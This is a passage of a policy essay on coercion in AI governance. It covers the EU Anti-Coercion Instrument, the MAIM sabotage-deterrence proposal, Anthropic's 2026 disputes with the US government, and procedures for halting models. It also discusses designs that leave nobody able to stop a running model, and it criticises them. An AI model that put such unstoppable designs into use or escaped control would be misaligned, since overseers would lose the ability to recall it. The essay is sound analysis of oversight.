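The EU has tried to use its large market as a standing deterrent. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, adopted in November 2023, lets it respond to economic pressure with tariffs, limits on services and investment, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on intellectual property. China's treatment of Lithuania was the immediate reason for it. The Commission says the instrument will be most successful if the EU never needs to use it.

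The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) defines coercion much as this account does, but it requires a foreign state to apply or threaten a measure affecting trade or investment in order to change an act of the EU or a member state. The regulation would apply if the United States threatened to withhold chips until the EU dropped a fine under the AI Act. It probably would not apply if the United States made the same threat to a French developer to get a filter removed, because the demand would target a company. The developer could get help only by showing that the pressure was really aimed at its government.

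The regulation addresses the unclear line between regulatory and hostile measures. Officials must consider how severe a measure is, whether the foreign state has a pattern of interference, and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter. They must also consider whether the state is acting on a legitimate concern that is internationally recognised. An American restriction on a model that helps hackers might pass this last test even if it did great harm in Europe.

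The procedure is slow, and could take about 15 months to produce a first countermeasure if every stage took its full time. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a complaint. The Council, where member governments vote, then has eight to ten weeks to decide whether the measure is coercion. If it decides that it is, the Commission negotiates and has up to six months to judge whether countermeasures are needed. These normally take effect within three months of adoption. A developer that got no new chips for 15 months would have 28 per cent of its rivals' compute, on the earlier assumptions of 2.5-fold annual growth and 10 per cent annual failures. The EU can move faster in urgent cases, but is unlikely to act as quickly as a cloud provider can suspend an account.

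Two rules limit how much the instrument can deter. First, countermeasures may not exceed the injury to the EU. Suppose a foreign state threatens Europe and, if Europe refuses, would lose 4 itself and injure Europe by 4. Proportionate retaliation then raises $C$ to 8 at most, and with $B = 10$ the threshold rises from 29 to 44 per cent. A government that values the political prize highly may still find the threat worthwhile. The German Marshall Fund has the same worry about proportionality. Second, when the coercion is only a threat, countermeasures apply from the day the foreign state carries it out. A threat that makes Europe yield immediately therefore brings no retaliation, although the EU could ask for compensation.

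The EU has never used its Anti-Coercion Instrument. It came closest in January 2026, when Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries, six of them EU members, until they agreed to the sale of Greenland. The tariffs were to start at 10 per cent and rise to 25 per cent in June. Fortune (2026) reported that President Macron wanted to activate the instrument, and Ignacio García Bercero, a former EU trade negotiator, told DW that the threat was "the clearest possible case of coercion". The European Parliament asked the Commission to act, but the Commission held back, and Trump withdrew the threat.

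The prospect of retaliation may have contributed to that outcome, as SWP (2026), a German research institute, had thought it could, but Trump may equally have had other reasons. When a deterrent appears to work, outsiders usually can't tell what the other side would have done without it.

*Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) says that the EU has hesitated for political reasons and that it already has the legal means. Schaupp's own policy paper for GTPO, *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, puts more of the blame on the procedure. To declare that coercion has occurred, the Council needs a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. The paper examined 27 public cases of coercion against member states since 2016. The directly exposed countries never made up that majority, and no case involved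 more than seven of them. A declaration would therefore have needed votes from governments that had not been harmed, which would have had to risk retaliation on behalf of those that had.

Schaupp would let the Commission declare that coercion has taken place but leave member states in control of the response. France and Germany asked for a faster tool in October 2026. The plan goes further than Schaupp's proposal, according to a Politico report relayed by the Macedonian news site Denar. The Commission could start countermeasures, and member states would need a qualified majority to block them. Seven exposed countries would then need six allies to prevent a block, instead of eight to win approval, and fewer would be enough if the group had more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. Abstentions would in effect help the exposed countries.

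The Commission planned to present its proposal on 9 December. *Why a 'killer switch' to tackle Europe's trade issues with China* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in October there was still no legal text or defined trigger, and that many member states may resist giving Brussels such power. China's commerce ministry had already promised to respond "resolutely" to a related European plan, according to *China to respond with strong policy toolbox if EU presses ahead* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. A faster tool would make European threats easier to believe, but it would leave less time to find out whether a foreign order was coercion or a clumsy safety measure.

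The EU's anti-coercion instrument can also do harm if it goes unused. In 2021, while the Commission was designing it, ECFR's *Measured response* warned that without effective and credible countermeasures the instrument could carry more risks than benefits. A foreign government that saw the EU decline to act in its clearest case may now expect less resistance than if the instrument did not exist.

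### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most discussed proposal for deterrence in AI addresses bids for dominance rather than coercion. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They describe a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which no state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

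Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state with superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, could overpower its rivals, and that losing control of the system would also endanger them. Rivals therefore have strong reason to stop the project. The argument also assumes that they can discover it through espionage and have the means to disrupt it. Spies could tamper with a training run, hackers could attack a data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort a state could bomb the site. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes relations between the great powers. To make the situation more stable, they suggest that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections.

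In Snyder's terms, sabotage is mainly deterrence by denial, because it removes the advantage the state was trying to gain. Mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine it is compared to, relies instead on the threat of destroying the attacker's cities after an attack.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a bid for superintelligence may look like ordinary commercial training until late in the process, so a rival may not recognise it in time. Sabotage may also only delay a project that keeps backups and can use other data centres. And a state that wrongly believes it is about to lose might attack a harmless project and start a war.

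Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that states have long deterred each other without precise red lines. They also argue that the most dangerous step, letting AI systems do AI research largely by themselves, would be hard to hide because it would need so much compute and so many people. Sabotage need not destroy a project for good if a rival can repeat the sabotage or use the delay to negotiate. They think the alternatives, such as an unrestrained race or a treaty nobody can verify, are worse.

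The reply about red lines is reasonable up to a point, since vague threats have often restrained states. The reply about visibility depends on how well developers guard their work. If they reached RAND's highest security level, rivals would see less and have more trouble interfering, so stronger defences against theft could make this kind of deterrence less stable. The danger of a mistaken attack is the hardest objection to answer. Rivals would want to sabotage a threatening project, but the fear of sabotage might not keep everyone calm.

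Even if MAIM works, it offers little help to a developer facing a licence refusal or a suspended cloud account. A threat to attack a data centre is believable only when the stakes are very high, and no government would attack another's data centres over a ministry's demand for user logs. MAIM is meant to prevent one rare, enormous step by a rival state, whereas economic and legal pressure comes in many small demands, often from an ally or the developer's own government, and usually under some legal authority.

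The practical advice conflicts as well. MAIM is more stable when states know where the largest AI projects are and can still damage them, but a developer that wants to resist coercion does better with capacity spread over several countries and plans that officials cannot easily disrupt. Under MAIM, states also threaten a developer's data centres to deter each other, and the developer may have no say in the policy that puts them at risk.

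## Whether developers should be able to resist their own government

A developer under pressure from a foreign state can ask its own government for help, but when the pressure comes from its own government, it has to obey or resist. Anthropic did both in 2026. In February it refused the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in June it withdrew two models within hours of a letter from the Commerce Department. The same person may well think it was right to resist in the first case and to obey in the second.

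### The argument for resistance

The argument is that advanced AI gives great power to whoever directs it, that governments may abuse this power before courts can stop them, and that some protection must therefore work before a court rules.

Governments have usually needed many people's help to oppress others, and some of those people refuse. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, points out that trained soldiers are more likely than automated drones to object to an unlawful order. He also warns that a model could infer intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available data. But no single developer controls these capabilities. The Pentagon had other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal could at most delay it. Supporters of resistance can reply that delay is valuable and that few companies make the most capable models. But the fewer such companies there are, the more one company's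 refusal resembles a veto over an elected government, which also gives opponents of resistance an argument.

The second premise is that governments may abuse the power. Secrecy makes this easier by keeping the usual checks from working. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, Roosevelt's vice-president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died. Companies can abuse power too, and voters can remove a government but not a company's board. Amodei doubts that either can safely have full control. But governments have police and armies, and a leader who used AI to stay in office might never face a fair election again. William MacAskill, in his note for Forethought, thinks that few democratic leaders want authoritarian rule, so the premise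 rests on a small chance of enormous harm.

Anthropic's second lawsuit against the Pentagon is some evidence that courts may act too late. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend one of the company's two designations as a supply chain risk. It upheld that designation on 25 September, 200 days after the company asked for a review, according to the dates in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon had told its staff on 6 March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives a final deadline of 30 September. Under either deadline, a ruling for Anthropic would have come too late to prevent most of the disruption. In October, the company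 asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

The delay also weakened one of Anthropic's legal arguments. The Pentagon had skipped the advance notice that the law normally requires. By the time the court ruled, Anthropic had seen the evidence, and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had refused its request to reconsider. The majority therefore held that the lack of notice had done no harm.

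Courts can act faster than this. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the other measures after 17 days. And if the D.C. Circuit's majority was right about the law, Anthropic lost nothing it was entitled to keep because of that court's delay. When the judges refused to suspend the designation, they described the danger as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The premise that courts act too slowly is much stronger for harm that, unlike the loss of a contract, nobody can reverse. A court cannot make officials forget what they have learned about a citizen, and people under secret surveillance may never find out that they have a reason to sue.

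The conclusion is harder to defend than the premises. Whoever gets their way until the ruling may win everything that matters. If a developer can keep a dangerous model running through months of appeals, the harm may be done before it loses. The protection also doesn't have to come from the developer, since a judge can suspend an order for a few days, or a law can delay certain kinds of order automatically. The argument therefore supports quick, independent review more strongly than it supports a company's power to refuse.

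### The argument against resistance

One argument against letting developers resist their own government is that nobody elected them. In January 2026 Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its contracts for AI services. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, gives the reasoning behind such a clause for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of something the armed forces depend on.

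The D.C. Circuit's majority found this worry reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Both incidents are weaker evidence than they sound, since the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic fixed the problem, and Anthropic says the Pentagon misunderstood its questions about the operation.

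A supplier that refuses a contract term does not govern anyone, and the government can buy elsewhere or ask Congress for a law. Limiting a contract to "lawful" uses also protects people only as far as the law does. Amodei notes that American authorities can buy people's data from private companies and analyse it in bulk, under rules that were not written with AI in mind. Officials have a strong case for a use that legislators recently considered and allowed, but a weaker one for a use that is legal only because nobody had thought of it.

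The government's best argument is that it may need to act quickly. If attackers are already using a model, even a week of hearings may be too long. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, presented the June export order as a reluctant last resort against a company that he said had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

But officials can be wrong about an emergency. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon's fear of sabotage by Anthropic came from a basic misunderstanding of the technology, which the company could easily have corrected if asked. Rozenshtein notes that in June the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. This is hard to reconcile with an urgent danger. Such mistakes are a reason to let each emergency order last only a short time, but they do not show that a government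 should lack emergency powers.

The last objection is that a company beyond the reach of the law is itself dangerous. If no court can compel a developer, it can ignore a safety rule or its users' rights as easily as an abusive order. Amodei cites the East India Company as a business that took on some of the powers of a state. Most resistance does not go nearly this far. A company that sues the government, for example, is asking a court to settle the dispute.

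### Forms of resistance

**Litigation** is fully compatible with the rule of law, which depends on people being able to challenge officials in court. While the case is pending, the developer obeys the order unless a judge suspends it. But the government can use several legal powers at once, and judges often defer to it on national security. The D.C. Circuit, for example, considered only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed to win only one of its two cases to create risks for everyone who relies on Anthropic's models.

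**Refusing a contract** is also compatible, unless a valid law requires the company to supply the product. But the D.C. Circuit has made refusal riskier. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to do its job, and the majority applied this to Anthropic, which openly limits how customers use its model. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the government may now be able to use a power associated with hostile suppliers against domestic companies whose restrictions get in its way.

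Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the Act covered deception and sabotage, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the choice to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Her concern is sound even if the majority read the statute correctly. A company's freedom to refuse one customer is worth much less if that customer can stop others from buying. The damage is limited for now because the upheld designation covers only work for the Pentagon, and Lin's judgment still blocks the wider ban.

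**Publicity** lets voters and legislators judge a dispute, and American law protects it as speech. But a developer may be under a valid secrecy order, and publishing the details of a flaw could help attackers. It can also be hard to prove that officials punished a company for speaking. Lin found that they had, but the D.C. Circuit, ruling on a separate designation, found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

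**Spreading assets across jurisdictions** is normal for an international business and legal if the company follows export rules. The home state can still order executives to switch off servers abroad, and each host state gains some power over the company. Purpose and timing matter. A developer that opens a foreign data centre for its customers is in a different position from one that moves its weights abroad overnight because it expects an order to hand them over.

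Some technical designs that make compliance impossible are reasonable. For example, a company can leave out an ability it does not need, such as the ability to read its customers' encrypted files. Anthropic's lack of access to the Pentagon's copies of Claude helped the company in court. Somebody remained in control of those copies, because the Pentagon could still stop using them.

It is much harder to defend a design that leaves nobody able to stop a running model, or one that destroys the weights if officials demand them. The developer has then decided how to answer every future order before seeing any of them. A company that challenges an order in court can drop the case if it realises it was wrong, but it cannot reverse a design like this. The same design that blocks an abusive demand also blocks a recall of a model that is helping people build weapons, even after a judge has heard both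 sides and upheld the recall.

### Who should be able to stop a model

Amodei wants Congress to let the government block or reverse a model's release if tests show an unacceptable risk, a power the government does not clearly have now. Models trained with more than a set amount of compute would have to be tested by a qualified third party, either a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up those dangers. Amodei insists on protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but his essay does not specify them. He runs a company that would be subject to this power, which makes the proposal more credible, though large developers can also afford mandatory testing more easily than small ones.

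The Miami Herald reports that the administration's official policy relied on voluntary access to models. The June export order went much further. In practice, the administration has claimed the freedom to use models for any lawful purpose and to stop them at short notice, with no published standard for doing so. Rozenshtein concludes that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to provide meaningful standards and a defined process.

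Bostrom would leave AI development to companies whose shares people and governments around the world can buy. The host government could still block a product or halt work on more advanced models until they met safety standards. In return it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. He suggests several ways to make this promise believable. The company could keep weights and data centres abroad, so that a government trying to confiscate the business would get only part of it. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would run only while enough of them kept sending signed messages.

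These measures mainly protect investors. A government that pays a fair price for a surveillance system takes nothing from shareholders, who may welcome the business. Foreign-held keys are easier to defend if the host state's legislature has agreed to them in a treaty than if a company installs them on its own.

MacAskill wants no single country to control superintelligence, because that country's leaders might establish a world dictatorship. He expects a coalition to be safer than one democracy because each member would fear the others and insist on checks. In his proposed joint project, the United States would hold a majority of votes, but releasing weights, deploying a model or changing its basic aims would require two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members. One of his doubts is that the plan might concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

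### Two invented orders

Suppose officials find that a new model, after a simple bypass of its safeguards, will guide a user through an attack on a city's water system. They order the developer to withdraw the model within six hours. In a second case, officials order a developer to remove the limits that stop its model from profiling citizens from their location and purchase records. They say current law permits this and forbid the developer to tell anyone.

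| Position | Withdraw the dangerous model | Remove the surveillance limits |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The government can insist if a third-party assessment supports it | The proposed power does not cover it |
| The administration | The government can insist immediately | A supplier should accept any lawful use |
| Bostrom | The host government can insist | The host state's law decides, and the protections for investors may not apply |
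| MacAskill | Members may need a two-thirds vote, though shutdown switches could work sooner | Members would probably need a two-thirds vote |

Amodei's proposal separates the two cases best, but it would need a temporary emergency power because a third-party assessment might take longer than six hours. The administration's approach deals well with the water system case, but in the second case only existing surveillance law would protect citizens. If withdrawing a model counts as a deployment decision, MacAskill's voting rule has the opposite weakness, because a few hesitant governments could keep a dangerous model in service.

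A simple calculation helps to decide which orders should take effect before a ruling. Let $q$ be the chance that an order is justified, as an independent reviewer sees it on the first day, and let the full ruling take $T$ days. Each day of waiting costs $D$ if the order is justified. Each day of obeying costs $H$ if it is unjustified, and obeying an unjustified order also does an amount of harm $K$ that no later ruling can undo. Obeying at once is better on average when

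$$q > \frac{HT + K}{DT + HT + K} .$$

For the withdrawal, suppose $D = 50$, $H = 2$ and $K = 0$ because users can get the model back later. The developer should obey at once if there is more than a 4 per cent chance that the order is justified. For the surveillance order, suppose $D = 1$, $H = 1$ and $K = 100$ because nobody can take back what officials have learned. If the ruling takes seven days, the developer should obey at once only if that chance is above 94 per cent.

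If the ruling takes 200 days, as in the D.C. Circuit, the second threshold falls to 60 per cent, because the delay would do so much harm to a justified programme. Slow courts strengthen the case for obeying doubtful orders. These numbers are invented, and real officials tend to exaggerate $D$, but the difference between the two orders does not depend on the exact figures. An order to stop something reversible can usually take effect before a ruling, but an order to do something irreversible usually should not.

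### A procedure for both orders

Published criteria would separate the two cases at the start. A law could list the dangers that justify an emergency withdrawal, beginning with Amodei's four, and state that this power never covers an order to add an ability or remove a limit. Because new dangers will appear, the law could also allow withdrawals for unlisted ones, but make those withdrawals expire sooner.

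Officials should also have to put their evidence in writing. Lin held that before the government labels an American company a security risk, it must normally tell the company, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it reply. She accepted an exception for urgent cases, such as a suspected terrorist group that would move its money if warned. For the water system, officials could send the bypass and their test results with the order, so the developer's engineers could reproduce the problem that night. If some evidence is secret, a judge with a security clearance can examine it.

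An emergency withdrawal could lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. The June order had no end date. With a fixed limit, officials would have to return with better evidence to keep an order in force. The order would also be less useful as a threat, since a developer that expects it to lapse has less reason to make unrelated concessions.

Independent review has to be quick and demanding enough to catch mistakes. A judge could appoint technical experts to repeat the government's tests within a few days. If the judge asks only whether the officials were reasonable, he or she may accept a confident but mistaken memorandum. For surveillance, the review should come before anyone removes the limits. Someone should also argue on behalf of citizens, because the developer may be happy to comply. Relying on companies to refuse protects the public poorly, because another supplier may agree.

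Some government uses of AI may be too important to leave to officials and a judge. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress approve major government AI systems, partly because no law written in advance can foresee every situation. Congress would be too slow for the water system, but it would have time to vote on a permanent surveillance system. A developer that still objected after Congress and the courts had approved the programme could leave that line of business, and its staff could resign.

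All this assumes that officials obey judges. If they don't, the case for technical resistance is much stronger, because the developer would no longer be defying a working legal system. But developers have to build such defences while the courts still work, before anyone knows whether the defences will be needed. One compromise is to divide the key needed to change a model's limits so that neither the developer's executives nor officials could use it without a judge's share. Either side could still switch off a dangerous model. Amodei suggests something similar for autonomous weapons, with a court or a legal review panel holding an off switch. Dividing the key would be useless if the judge always agreed with the government, and officials could still train their own model. But it would keep the limits in place until a court ruled.
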